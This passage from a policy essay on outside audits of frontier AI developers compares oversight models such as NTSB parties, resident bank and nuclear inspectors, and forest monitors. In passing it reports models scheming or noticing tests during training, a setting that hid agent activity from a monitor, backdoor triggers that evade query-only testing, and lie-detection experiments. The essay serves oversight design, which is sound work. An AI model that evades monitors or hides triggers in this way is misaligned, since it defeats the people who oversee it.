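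A frontier AI developer could respond to a fixed scope in a similar way. If outside experts examine only the models the company is about to release, it can keep its riskiest practices for models it uses internally. This can happen without deceit, because a busy safety team will naturally spend its time on what the auditors will check. Brundage and colleagues would therefore let auditors choose their own measures and change the scope as problems emerge, instead of only confirming results the company has selected.

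An examination without boundaries can go on for years and turn into a search for anything embarrassing. It would make sense for the audit body to set an initial scope in writing after hearing from the developer. The expert could then ask to widen it when she found a specific reason, and the body would have to answer within a few days. In the invented case of the faulty monitoring system, her reason would be that alarms from one cluster had stopped. The developer could comment on her request but not refuse it.

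### The party system in American accident investigation

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, has about 400 employees. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, it handles about 2,000 aviation cases a year and about 500 in other kinds of transport. It copes partly by borrowing experts from organisations that it designates as "parties" to an investigation. The process works like this:

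1. The investigator in charge chooses the parties. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), a party must be a person, organisation or agency whose staff, activities or products were involved in the accident, and it must be able to supply qualified technical people. After an air crash, the airline and the engine manufacturer might qualify. Only the Federal Aviation Administration, the aviation regulator, has a right to be a party. For everyone else the decision is final, and the NTSB allows no appeal.
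2. Each party proposes its representatives. Lawyers acting as such cannot serve, and neither can anyone who represents insurers or people claiming compensation. Where possible, the party must also choose someone who had no direct involvement in the accident. On a form from the NTSB, representatives certify that they have come to help the safety investigation and not to prepare for a lawsuit.
3. The representatives help to establish the facts. They follow the investigators' instructions and need permission to see wreckage or records, and the NTSB alone decides how and when to test the evidence. It may show one party's confidential information to the others. If a party reviews its own procedures because of the accident, it must tell the investigator and hand over the findings.
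4. The parties can give the NTSB their own account in writing. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) allows any organisation involved in the accident to propose findings, a probable cause and safety recommendations.
5. The NTSB analyses the facts by itself. Its five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, then vote on the probable cause, as guidance from the NTSB (2024) explains. The parties have no vote.

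The NTSB can suspend or remove a party that disobeys instructions, withholds information or otherwise harms or disrupts the investigation. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), a party to a public hearing also loses its status if its representative acts for claimants or insurers. These are mostly good grounds for removal, because they concern what a party does rather than what it concludes. The exception is disruption, because an official could call someone disruptive for repeatedly asking an awkward question.

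The main criticism is that the parties have a stake in the result. A manufacturer qualifies because its product was involved in the accident, which is also why it may face lawsuits. It would rather the investigators blamed the pilot than a valve it designed. It also knows more about the valve than the investigators do, so it may be able to steer them away from the right test without lying. The certificate its representative signs does not change this incentive, and its terms allow litigants to use facts from the investigation later. Nobody who represents the victims' compensation claims can be a party, so the people most eager to find fault with the manufacturer are excluded.

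The system has some protection against this. The airline may want to blame the valve while the manufacturer wants to blame the pilot, and each has experts who can spot weaknesses in the other's account. The NTSB also does the analysis itself, without the parties. But sometimes the parties share an interest. If the airline and the manufacturer would both prefer a finding that blames the weather, the NTSB's own staff have to notice the problem, and the agency uses parties because it has so few staff.

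An AI audit body should therefore be careful about what it copies from the NTSB. Most parties resemble the examined organisation more than they resemble an outside expert. A non-profit evaluator that had nothing to do with an accident would not qualify as a party. It makes sense to keep a manufacturer away from the conclusion, but much less sense to exclude an independent expert, who may have been appointed mainly for her judgement. The body could use developers' engineers as the NTSB uses parties, to explain their systems and help establish the facts, and let outside experts take part in the analysis as well.

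### Removal and the right to reply

The NTSB's approach to removal needs some additions for outside experts. An audit body could reasonably dismiss an expert who leaked secrets, hid a conflict of interest, did not do the work or prevented others from doing theirs. It should give written reasons and hear the expert's reply, and no official whose work the expert has criticised should make the decision. If the developer claimed that the expert was a security risk, the body might suspend her access while it looked into the claim, but only for a few days, because a longer suspension would let the developer get rid of her without proving the claim.

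In most organisations, formal removal is also less common than not renewing a contract, which requires no reasons and attracts no attention. An expert on a renewable one-year term may start to soften her reports in the tenth month. A single longer term, say four years with no renewal, would remove this pressure, but the audit body would have to put up with a poor choice for longer. Olken raises a related worry that bribery may become easier as auditors and villagers deal with each other repeatedly and get to know each other, and suggests frequent rotation as one answer. Experts who work permanently inside a developer would face a similar risk.

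The developer needs a fair chance to reply. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have structured opportunities to correct factual errors without gaining undue influence over the conclusions. But companies can present almost any disagreement as a factual error. If the expert writes that monitoring failed for five weeks and the logs show four, the developer should be able to have the number corrected. If the developer objects to the word "failed", it is disputing the conclusion and should do so in a published response.

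A few rules would help to keep these apart. The developer would comment in writing by a fixed date, and the expert would see the comments at the same time as the officials. The audit body would publish the developer's response with the report. Trade secrets need a separate procedure, and the NTSB has one that may be worth copying. The NTSB decides whether to disclose a company's confidential commercial information, but the Code of Federal Regulations requires it to let the company comment first and to give at least ten days' notice if it decides to disclose.

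### Choosing experts in a small field

All these procedures work better when there are many experts to choose from, but few people understand both how frontier AI developers build their systems and how those systems fail. Many of them learned this while working for a developer, and some still own shares in it. Others have never worked for one but would like to. A young researcher who examines a company this year may apply for a job there next year, and that prospect can affect her report even if nobody mentions it.

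To reduce these conflicts, Brundage and colleagues call for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing in either direction. They also want urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. It would be hard to find many people who know this work well and have no connection with it. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, both of which now assess developers from the inside, though this is no reason to dismiss the proposals.

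The safeguards all reduce the expertise available to the audit body. As an invented example, suppose that 50 people in the world could judge whether a system for monitoring AI agents works properly. Twenty of them work for developers. Of the other 30, 12 own shares in a developer, and another 8 own no shares but left a developer within the past two years. If the audit body excludes anyone with either kind of tie, it has 10 people left. If it instead excludes only people with ties to the developer under examination, and the 20 people with ties are spread evenly across four developers, it loses 5 and has 25 left.

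The narrower rule is much cheaper, but it lets in people who own shares in a rival and could gain if the developer had to delay a release. The audit body could ask them to sell their shares, although shares in a private company are often hard to sell. It could also let them answer technical questions without taking part in the finding.

Requiring experts to disclose their interests is the easiest safeguard to adopt because it excludes nobody. It is also the weakest, because a reader who learns that an expert owns shares in the developer has reason to distrust a favorable report but still cannot tell whether it is wrong.

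Cooling-off periods have larger drawbacks than they first appear to. Someone who has to wait two years after leaving a developer may have detailed knowledge of tools that the company has since replaced. A ban on joining a developer after an audit would discourage younger researchers in particular, because developers are among their most likely employers. The audit body could pay people during the waiting period if it had the money.

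An audit body could partly manage conflicts of interest by appointing experts in teams. Brundage and colleagues recommend subcontracting and consortia when a single organisation lacks the necessary range of skills, and the same approach could be used for conflicts. A former employee who knows where the developer keeps its logs could work with someone who has no ties to the company and would write the finding. However, more people would see the developer's secrets, and the independent member might rely too heavily on the former employee.

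Enforcement is also difficult in a small field. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises accounting firms in the United States. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. Losing accreditation would be a serious threat if there were dozens of auditors, but with only four, the supervisor might hesitate to close one because the remaining three could not do all the work.

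An audit body that cannot apply every safeguard should probably be strict about experts' current financial ties and more lenient about their past employment. Audit bodies often appoint former employees for their knowledge of the company, and owning its shares does not help them examine it.

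## Continuous presence on site

Even an expert whom nobody can easily dismiss will miss a lot if she sees the developer for only a few weeks a year. A continuous presence lets her look at any time without arranging another visit, though she need not be there every day.

The alternative to continuous presence is to visit the site. Periodic visits follow a calendar, for example every three months. Event-triggered visits follow an event such as an accident or a major change in what the developer's AI agents are allowed to do. Unannounced visits happen when the inspector chooses, so the developer has no time to prepare.

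### What a visitor would miss

AI models change during training, and tests of the finished model may not reveal all of those changes. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's o3 model, whose rate of mentioning that it might be taking a test rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. They also warn that a model may start scheming (covertly pursuing its own goal while appearing to follow instructions) and that the signs may disappear before training ends. A visitor could still find those signs if the developer had kept earlier versions of the model, but would need a reason to ask for those versions.

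Informal practice is also hard to see on a visit. A written policy may require a safety manager to review every serious alarm, while the engineers know that nobody does so in the week before a release. An expert who attends the meetings can notice the difference. Employees may also tell her about worries they have not raised with management. But Charnock and colleagues point out that her presence could make some employees more guarded, or lead them to move sensitive discussions to channels she cannot see.

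Continuous presence also helps experts check repairs. At Anthropic, METR found that changing a single setting could relabel an AI agent's activity so that the monitoring system ignored it. A visiting expert can confirm that the developer has fixed such a flaw, but one who stays on site can also test it again after the next software update, which may bring the flaw back.

In Olken's study of village roads, audits during construction worked no better than later ones, which is a reason for some caution about continuous presence. However, engineers could dig up a finished road to see what was in it. An AI developer may overwrite its monitoring settings and delete old logs, so continuous presence is probably more useful at an AI developer than on a building site.

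### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants and banks

The two most cited models are both American and use government officials. They show how continuous presence works, but neither is an arrangement for outside experts.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) posts its own employees, called resident inspectors, at nuclear power plants. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, the NRC's predecessor began a trial in 1974, and the NRC assigned 20 inspectors in 1978. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania sped up the programme, and by 1981 every operating site had a resident inspector. Each plant now has at least two.

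Federal regulations require a nuclear plant to give the NRC's resident inspectors free office space and the same immediate access that regular employees have. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. The residents report to the NRC, which can fine the operator or order a reactor to shut down. Inspectors from regional offices and headquarters carry out additional inspections, and a recent NRC policy lets regional managers use other staff, such as technical reviewers, to cover a site while no resident is there.

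Residents usually live near their plant, but the NRC discourages them from joining social activities that involve plant employees, and they must disclose any earlier relationships with plant staff or contractors. A resident can stay at one plant for no more than seven years (NRC 2022), up from five previously. In a 1997 paper on the change, NRC staff said they thought the five-year limit had helped keep inspectors objective, but they also wanted to preserve experience. By 2002, the median senior resident had about six years' experience, three of them at the current site, according to NRC figures.

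The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, keeps examiners permanently on site at those with more than $500 billion in assets. At other banks, it generally does a full on-site review every 12 to 18 months, according to the OCC's *Examinations Overview*. Independent Banker's *OCC* (2023) reports that the agency had 3,509 employees, that 63.8% of them were examiners, and that 31% of the examiners worked on large banks. That is about 690 people, though not all of them work inside a bank. These examiners must move to another bank at least every five years.

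Bank examiners can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that the bank has to address, and the OCC can follow it with an enforcement order. But examiners' presence and powers depend partly on who runs the agency. *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that the Comptroller, Jonathan Gould, announced limits in September on how many days examiners can spend at banks. A month earlier, the OCC and the FDIC had issued a rule that gives material financial risks priority over concerns about policies, processes and documentation, according to Mondaq's *OCC And FDIC Overhaul Bank Supervision, MRAs, And Enforcement Framework* (2026). A similar rule for AI would be a serious problem, because much of what an expert learns on site concerns process, such as whether anyone reads the alarms.

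### Forest monitors in Cambodia

Independent forest monitoring is a closer comparison, because outsiders joined the state's work. In the 1990s Cambodia was losing its forests to illegal logging, which soldiers and politicians often helped. Foreign donors wanted someone independent to check whether officials recorded forest crimes and acted on them. According to a study by ODI, a British think tank, private inspection firms showed little interest because the fee seemed too small for the risk to their reputations. The donors chose Global Witness, a British campaign group that had published eleven reports on Cambodia. The government accepted the group in December 1999, largely because a $30 million World Bank loan required a monitor.

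Global Witness's task was to audit the forestry department and the environment ministry's inspectors. It could visit forests without an escort and see official records on logging concessions, the areas the state had leased to timber companies. It therefore had a continuing role alongside the state's inspectors, but not inside the companies.

The agreement contained no means of enforcing these rights. Officials repeatedly withheld access, and some companies turned the monitors away despite their letter from a body representing the Council of Ministers. In 2001 Global Witness gathered evidence that one company was logging outside its boundary. The company obtained an injunction that stopped further inspection of its plywood factory. The forestry department had the injunction lifted five days later, but by then there was no evidence to find.

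Relations collapsed in early 2001, after a cooperative first year. Global Witness had continued to campaign in Cambodia with a separate team, and critics accused it of using what the monitors learned for its campaigns. It also released evidence about the logging company without the forestry department's approval. Global Witness later publicised police violence at a December 2002 protest outside the department. The government filed a criminal complaint against the group's coordinator, withdrew it under donor pressure, and ended the contract in April 2003.

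Its replacement was SGS, a Swiss inspection company with no history of campaigning. Under the new terms, SGS was not to carry out inspections mainly to detect crimes, and forestry officials were to arrange its field visits. SGS mostly checked the government's case-tracking system. Donors had wanted a quieter monitor, but some later complained that SGS interpreted its task too narrowly. The Phnom Penh Post's *Who's watching the forests?* reports that SGS's contract expired in December 2005, and that donors and campaign groups were reluctant to be drawn back into monitoring.

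ODI warns against concluding that campaign groups make better monitors than companies, because donors had lost much of their interest by the time SGS arrived. The warning is fair, since Global Witness, by its own admission, had little effect on how the government agencies worked, although it filed dozens of crime reports and taught outsiders a great deal about who profited from the logging.

### Joint missions in Cameroon

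Global Witness began similar work in Cameroon in 2000, again with money from foreign donors. This time the agreement gave it a more definite place in the state's inspections. Under Global Witness' *Terms of Reference for the transition phase of the Project* (2002), which the government also signed:

- The forestry ministry had to name the monitor as a member of every inspection team from its Central Control Unit, and the monitor could join a mission late.
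- The monitor could see all documents about these missions without asking permission.
- It could write comments in the margins of the official report, and it sent the minister its own report on each mission.
- If it requested a mission because of a complaint and the ministry did not authorise one within a working week, it could go without the ministry's inspectors to check the facts.
- It met officials every month to find out what had happened in each case.

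An AI audit body could usefully copy the one-week rule. Under that rule, officials who would rather not know about a problem cannot block an inspection by not answering a letter.

A Reading Committee of enforcement officers, the monitor and donor representatives checked the mission reports before they went to the minister for approval. Fometé and Cerutti (2008), in *Verification in the Forest Sector in Cameroon*, credit the committee with helping to win the ministry's acceptance of the monitoring. But the minister decided when the committee met, and its meetings became much less frequent. He also set the fines in private. The monitor could publish a report without a validation meeting if the ministry delayed one by 30 days, but publication did not force anyone to pay a fine.

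From May 2002 until March 2005, Global Witness worked under a contract that ran for only two months at a time. It did not bid for the next phase because, it says, the new structure threatened the monitor's independence. Another British organisation, Resource Extraction Monitoring, was the only bidder and took over. A third monitor, AGRECO-CEW, then worked until 2013.

Fometé and Cerutti report that illegal activity in Cameroon's main logging areas fell after 2001. They give the monitoring some of the credit, but companies had also regained access to legal permits. The inspectors still had many of the problems of the late 1990s, including a lack of vehicles, maps and basic data. Civil society groups were more positive. Their *Position Note on Improving Monitoring of Logging Through Observation by Forest Communities* (2014) credits the monitors with better records of offences and a stronger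 basis for sanctions. Both accounts could be right, since inspectors can document offences well in a country where the minister decides what to do about them.

### Whether closeness breeds loyalty

An examiner who works beside the same people for years may come to see things their way. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision of banks. His 2009 report described supervisors who deferred too much to the banks and a culture that discouraged people from speaking up. Beim relied on interviews, which are good evidence of what the staff believed but weaker evidence that working inside the banks caused the deference, because supervisors at a timid institution might have deferred even if they had worked elsewhere.

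The OCC commissioned its own review from current and former supervisors, most of them from abroad. American Banker's *Examiners in Residence Should Be Pulled Out of Megabanks* reports that in 2013 they advised it to move examiners who had spent more than five years at a large bank into shared offices elsewhere. They worried that examiners would get too close to management and that people who saw only one bank would miss problems common to several. The OCC had recently drawn criticism for missing the "London Whale" trading losses at JPMorgan. In 2014 it announced that it would reduce the number of resident examiners and rotate the rest every five years. According to Compliance Week, it also planned to have 100 specialists on the team that looks across banks, up from 21.

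The OCC kept the rotation but gave up on moving the examiners out. Zacks (2019) attributes this to the cost of office space and the burden of travelling back and forth. The US Government Accountability Office, the national audit office, was not satisfied with the OCC's wider precautions. In *Large Bank Supervision*, it made nine recommendations for managing the risk that banks would capture their supervisors. The OCC agreed with one and disagreed with five.

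Experienced supervisors take this risk seriously, but it is hard to say how much rotation reduces it. Researchers would have to compare similar banks whose examiners had stayed for different lengths of time. They would also need to know what the examiners had missed, which often becomes clear only when a bank gets into trouble. Examiners may have missed the London Whale losses because they trusted the managers, or because the trades were hard to understand.

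The Cambodian case suggests that money and career prospects may matter at least as much as closeness to officials. Global Witness worked with the same officials for more than three years and became more hostile to them, perhaps because its reputation depended on exposing wrongdoing. SGS earned most of its Cambodian income from other work, and some observers doubted that it would risk that income for a small monitoring contract.

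Frequent rotation also means that experts spend more of their time learning a developer's systems. If an expert needs three months to do so, that takes up a quarter of a one-year posting but only about 8% of a three-year posting. Rotation would also expose each developer's secrets to more people. Limits on social contact would be less disruptive, but they could deprive experts of the casual conversations that make presence useful.

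Charnock et al. suggest that colleagues who do not work at the developer periodically review the embedded evaluators' findings. This would help guard against loyalty to the developer, although the reviewers would depend on the embedded team for much of their information. Bank supervision also has a cooling-off period, under which senior US examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised.

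### How long to stay and when to come

Charnock and colleagues apply these ideas to AI developers and compare three lengths of assessment. A fixed period helps both sides plan their staff and budgets. But they must choose the length before the evaluators understand the systems, and a deadline discourages following up on unexpected findings. METR and Redwood Research, another evaluator, planned to spend two days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack but needed six.

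A flexible assessment continues until the evaluators have completed the agreed tests or answered each question with enough confidence, so they have time to repeat a test that went wrong. But the developer may disagree about when the evidence is sufficient, and the work could take too long unless the parties set a time limit.

Continuous assessment costs the most, but it lets evaluators investigate changes as they happen, follow repairs to completion, and avoid renegotiating access after every incident. Charnock and colleagues think that the pace of frontier AI development already justifies the cost. They accept that periodic reviews might do nearly as well where internal systems change slowly, but expect such cases to be uncommon. Their argument is plausible but rests mainly on reasoning and comparisons with other industries. When they wrote, in September 2026, evaluators had completed only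 two embedded assessments of frontier developers, both short, so nobody could compare the results of assessments of different lengths.

Periodic reviews of flexible length would be acceptable in the interim. A regular schedule prevents a developer from inviting evaluators only when it expects a good result, but it also gives the developer time to prepare. Extra visits after an incident or a major change still depend on the developer reporting it.

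Unannounced checks would partly solve this, though perhaps less well than one might expect. Suppose, as in the invented case, that a monitoring system fails for five weeks of the year, and that any check during those weeks would reveal it. Four checks on random days would have about a 33% chance of catching the failure, and 12 checks about a 70% chance. Charnock and colleagues add that a developer may need time to vet visitors, prepare laptops and arrange supervision. An audit body could do most of this in advance, so that an expert already has a working pass and account when she arrives.

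### How many people it would take

METR had six people embedded at Anthropic in October 2026. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs gave Global Security Mag his opinion that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and said that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners.

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to cover at least three areas: the monitoring of AI agents, the security controls on those agents, and whether models behave as their developers intend. If each area needs two people on site, so that one can check the other's work, these three areas require six posts per developer. If embedded experts also take a year away after every three years, to reduce familiarity and let their knowledge of trade secrets go out of date, filling six posts requires eight people. This estimate adds two reviewers per developer who never work on site.

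| | One developer | Five developers |
|---|---|---|
| On-site posts | 6 | 30 |
| Outside reviewers | 2 | 10 |
| Extra people to cover the years away | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 10 | 50 |

Fifty people is few compared with the OCC's roughly 690 examiners for large banks, but it is a lot to recruit from such a small field. Charnock and colleagues expect that evaluators will at first have to move staff from research and pre-release testing, but hope that demand will enlarge the field.

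The interim approach needs far fewer people. If teams of six experts visited each of five developers four times a year for three weeks at a time, the visits would take 360 working weeks. At 45 working weeks per person, that would require eight full-time experts, or perhaps 16 if preparation and writing took as long as the visits. Each developer would have no outside expert on site for 40 weeks of the year.

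An official body could also fill half of the permanent posts with its own staff. With one official and one outside expert in each area, five developers would have 15 outsiders on site instead of 30. The officials could keep up the daily presence while experts rotated, and the experts would depend less on the body for their careers. The body would still have to let the experts inspect things without an official beside them, as Global Witness could in Cameroon when the ministry did not respond.

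## What outside experts may see and ask

Continuous presence is of little use to an expert who has no information rights.

### The four parts of an information right

A law or agreement has to settle four matters to create an information right:

- What it covers. A claim to "relevant information" is broad but invites arguments about relevance. A claim to "the original logs of every system that monitors AI agents" is narrower and harder to dodge.
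- Who must supply the material, and by when. If the duty falls on the company in general, each department can wait for another to act. A named officer and a deadline make this harder.
- Which grounds justify a refusal. "Security" could cover almost anything, while "disclosure would let an attacker bypass a safeguard now in use" is something a third person can check.
- Who decides a dispute. If the company itself decides whether its refusal is justified, a careful list of grounds will not help the expert much.

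An expert whose access depends on the holder's discretion has permission, not a right, however much she is shown. If the holder refuses an awkward request, she has to go without. Three outside researchers worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the researchers worked on seven questions agreed beforehand and could not query the main model involved. They may have had enough material for those questions, but they could not insist on investigating others.

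Discretion can also affect what an expert asks for. An expert who hopes the developer will invite her back may not make the request most likely to annoy it, so there is no refusal for anyone to notice.

### Kinds of access to an AI system

A language model consists of billions of numbers called weights, which training adjusts. When the model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces intermediate values called activations. An outside expert may see all of this or only the final reply, and what she can conclude depends on how much she can see.

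| What the expert can use | What she can do with it | What she can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only ("black box") | Send prompts and read the replies | That the model can do something, if she sees it happen; much less if she does not |
| Some internal information ("grey box") | See, for example, how likely the model was to choose each word | How often an unusual reply would occur, with fewer tests |
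| Weights and activations ("white box") | Search automatically for prompts that cause failures, retrain the model, study its inner workings | Whether it has abilities that it does not normally show, and sometimes why it fails |
| Training data and records | Check what the model learned from and how the developer tested it | Whether the developer's claims match its records |
| Staff and documents | Ask who decided what, and compare policy with practice | Whether safeguards work as the developer describes |

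Writers disagree about where grey-box access ends and white-box access begins. For example, some count fine-tuning (retraining a model on new examples) as white-box access, while others count it as grey-box. A law that granted "grey-box access" would therefore be ambiguous, and listing the operations an expert may perform would be safer.

The last two rows matter most in the hypothetical case of the faulty monitoring system, because an expert could have all the weights of the developer's best model and still never discover that alarms from one cluster had stopped.

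### The argument against query-only audits

The debate about access to AI systems largely goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). At the time, outside auditors of the leading models could usually do little more than send prompts and read replies. In 2021, while lobbying on the AI Act, Google had told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

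They argue against relying on queries for three reasons. A model accepts too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and can miss a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour). Auditors also cannot tell whether the model or a separate filter blocked a dangerous request, so they do not know what would happen if the filter failed. Finally, a developer that knows the test questions can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

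White-box access helps with all of these. Auditors can use the model's internal values to search for harmful prompts much more efficiently than by trial and error, and they can fine-tune the model to bring out abilities that safety training has only suppressed. Casper and colleagues also want "outside-the-box" access, which includes training data, code, documentation and internal test results. They conclude that an audit report should always state what access the auditors had, because readers cannot interpret the result without knowing this.

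*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* is more moderate, treating query access as the minimum needed for an informative audit. Queries show how the system behaves, work on any kind of model and expose fewer secrets. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument, since a necessary minimum may not be enough. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, adds that queries do not explain a failure. A tester who gets past a safeguard by threatening to delete the model has found a weakness but does not know which part of the system caused it.

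Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, put the problem in mathematical form. Suppose a model behaves safely unless its input contains a certain trigger. The trigger appears in a small share ε of test inputs but in a larger share δ of real use. L is how much worse the model behaves when it meets the trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1. An evaluator who draws m random test inputs, and cannot tell in advance whether the model is safe or unsafe, faces this limit in the worse of the two cases:

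expected error in the estimated risk ≥ (δL / 4) × (1 − ε)^m

For example, suppose the trigger appears in one test input in 10,000 but in a fifth of real use, and L is 1. After 1,000 tests, the evaluator has only about a 10% chance of having seen the trigger. The formula gives 0.05 × 0.905, so her estimate will be wrong by at least 4.5 percentage points on average, whatever statistical method she uses. To see a trigger with probability 1 − η, she needs about ln(1/η)/ε tests. That is 2,996 tests for a 95% chance of seeing a trigger that appears in one input in 1,000.

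This worst-case limit assumes that the model shows no sign of the fault until it meets the trigger, and that the evaluator draws tests at random. An evaluator with a good hunch could do better, although Srivastava also proves a weaker limit for evaluators who choose each test based on earlier results.

Srivastava then shows that an expert who can look inside the model with a reasonably accurate detector is not limited by how rare the trigger is in tests. But the proof assumes this expert also has a sample of real users' inputs, which the first evaluator lacks. Those inputs would solve much of the problem even without access to the model's internals. By a standard statistical bound, 185 randomly chosen real inputs would be enough to estimate the rate of bad behaviour to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence, as long as the expert could recognise bad behaviour. The result therefore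 supports a right to see usage records at least as strongly as a right to see weights.

### How far data and computing power can replace access

Developers resist giving access, so it would help to know whether an expert could manage with something else. Goyal, Cen and Ho set out to measure this by varying three resources together: how much of the model the auditor can see, how many queries she can make, and how much computing power she can use. They do not offer a general formula and doubt that a neat one exists. Their method works like this:

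1. Choose something to detect, such as lies, and a way to score the detector.
2. Choose a combination of resources, r.
3. Train detectors of several designs using only those resources, and call the best score P(r).
4. Repeat this for every combination, then look for combinations with the same score.

If two combinations have the same P(r), an auditor could substitute one for the other in that task. The method requires researchers to know the right answers already and to be able to try every level of access, so it suits a laboratory but not a real audit. P(r) is also a lower bound, because someone might invent a better detector that needs no more resources.

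Goyal and colleagues tested lie detection on four openly available language models that had either answered questions honestly or lied on instruction. They scored each detector by the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the approximate average scores below, "hidden layer" means the activations from one layer of the model, and the 0.73 is calculated from the gain of about 0.17 that they report for the extra transcripts.

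| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Thirty times as many transcripts did not quite make up for the missing layer, though on one of the four models, Mistral, extra transcripts could replace it. The layer closest to the output supplied nearly all the benefit, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A developer that refused to show the whole model could therefore have shown just that layer with little loss to this audit.

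The other two tasks used small, artificial models and gave different results. When auditors measured whether a model treated two groups of people differently, extra queries and computing power helped them more than deeper access to the model did. In the other task, the developer sometimes passed off the model's answer to one question as its answer to another. Auditors who saw only yes-or-no predictions could do no better than guess, no matter how many predictions they saw. They needed to see inside the model, and even the layer furthest from the output helped.

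The lie detectors also did much worse on kinds of lies that were absent from their training data. With all the data and access available, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind of lie it was close to chance. More transcripts often made this worse, probably because the detectors had learned features specific to one kind of lie. An expert looking for deception in a frontier model would not know in advance what kind to expect, so 0.67 is probably a better guide than 0.99 to how well the detectors would work.

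Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify access, data and computing power together for each kind of audit. This seems right, but a developer could misuse the idea by offering many extra queries in place of a log file that the audit needs. Their experiments cover only models. They say that their method could extend to documents and logs, but nobody should assume that these are interchangeable with queries.

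### Access levels and assurance levels

Two proposals from January 2026 try to give developers and evaluators a common vocabulary. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe what an evaluator receives:

- At Access Level 1, she can query the model, earlier versions of it and a version without safety training. She can read its written reasoning and switch off its filters. The developer tells her which safeguards it uses and how well they perform, but only makes assertions about its own tests.
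- Access Level 2 adds fine-tuning, word probabilities and a detailed description of the developer's test methods.
- Access Level 3 adds full access to activations, a breakdown of the training data, and complete internal reports and transcripts.

The first two levels of access require at least 20 working days and the third requires more, although some evaluators had been getting about a week. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues believed the levels match three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They thought developers could clearly provide the second level, but knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

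They also think that one aspect of access cannot replace another, since a backdoor may be very hard to find through queries even for someone with the entire training data. This appears to contradict Goyal and colleagues, but the two may be discussing different faults. Extra queries can improve the estimate of an average, such as a difference between two groups, much more reliably than they can reveal a trigger that almost never appears.

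Brundage and colleagues start with how confident an auditor can be in the conclusion, then work out what access that confidence requires. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which apply to a company as a whole.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can see | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | One system through queries, and a limited set of documents | Undisclosed systems, and gaps between documents and practice |
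| AAL-2 | Months | Some internals, samples of logs, past incidents, staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, relevant staff and safety-related messages, with authority to examine anything | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Everything, with tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | Methods of evasion that nobody has yet thought of |

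They estimate very roughly that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the time, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

In the invented case, an AAL-1 auditor would probably accept the developer's statement that monitoring covered all agent activity. An AAL-2 auditor would check samples of the logs. If the developer had 20 clusters and the auditor chose 5 at random, she would have a 25% chance of including the faulty one. Only an AAL-3 auditor could fully investigate anything she suspected.

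Brundage and colleagues also point out that developers keep many versions of their models, including research versions and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Outside experts should therefore have the right to a list of all these systems, because they cannot ask to see one they do not know exists.

### The experts who investigated the Ayotzinapa disappearances

On 26 September 2014, 43 students from a teacher-training college in Ayotzinapa, Mexico, disappeared in the nearby city of Iguala. Their families did not trust the official investigation. *An Unprecedented Exercise of International Supervision*, by de Robina and Aguilar, describes how the state's indifference led the families to ask for international help.

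That November, the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights (IACHR), part of the Organization of American States, agreed terms with the Mexican government and the families' representatives. Under the agreement, which IACHR (2014) announced on the 18th, the Commission chose a group of independent experts to help plan the search for the students, analyse the criminal investigation and assess the support for victims and their families. This was a good start by the standards of the earlier conditions, because the government under scrutiny did not choose the five experts and the group adopted its own procedures.

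The experts had access to the prosecutors' case file and interviewed survivors, relatives and detained suspects. This was enough for them to check the prosecutors' claim that a criminal gang had burned the students' bodies at a rubbish dump. In September 2015 they reported that the evidence did not support it.

The experts had less success with the army. They wanted to question soldiers from an infantry battalion based in Iguala about what they saw that night. The defence minister refused, saying that soldiers answered only to Mexican authorities. The government offered instead to have prosecutors put written questions to the soldiers. This is a poor substitute for an interview, because the questioner cannot follow up an evasive answer or notice that several witnesses are using the same phrases.

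The government also controlled how long the experts could stay. The Commission extended their mandate by two months in August 2015, and further extensions followed, but the government declined another one and they left in April 2016. That November, the human rights group PBI and eleven other organisations urged the president to ensure that the Commission's follow-up mechanism did not face similar "obstacles" (PBI, 2016).

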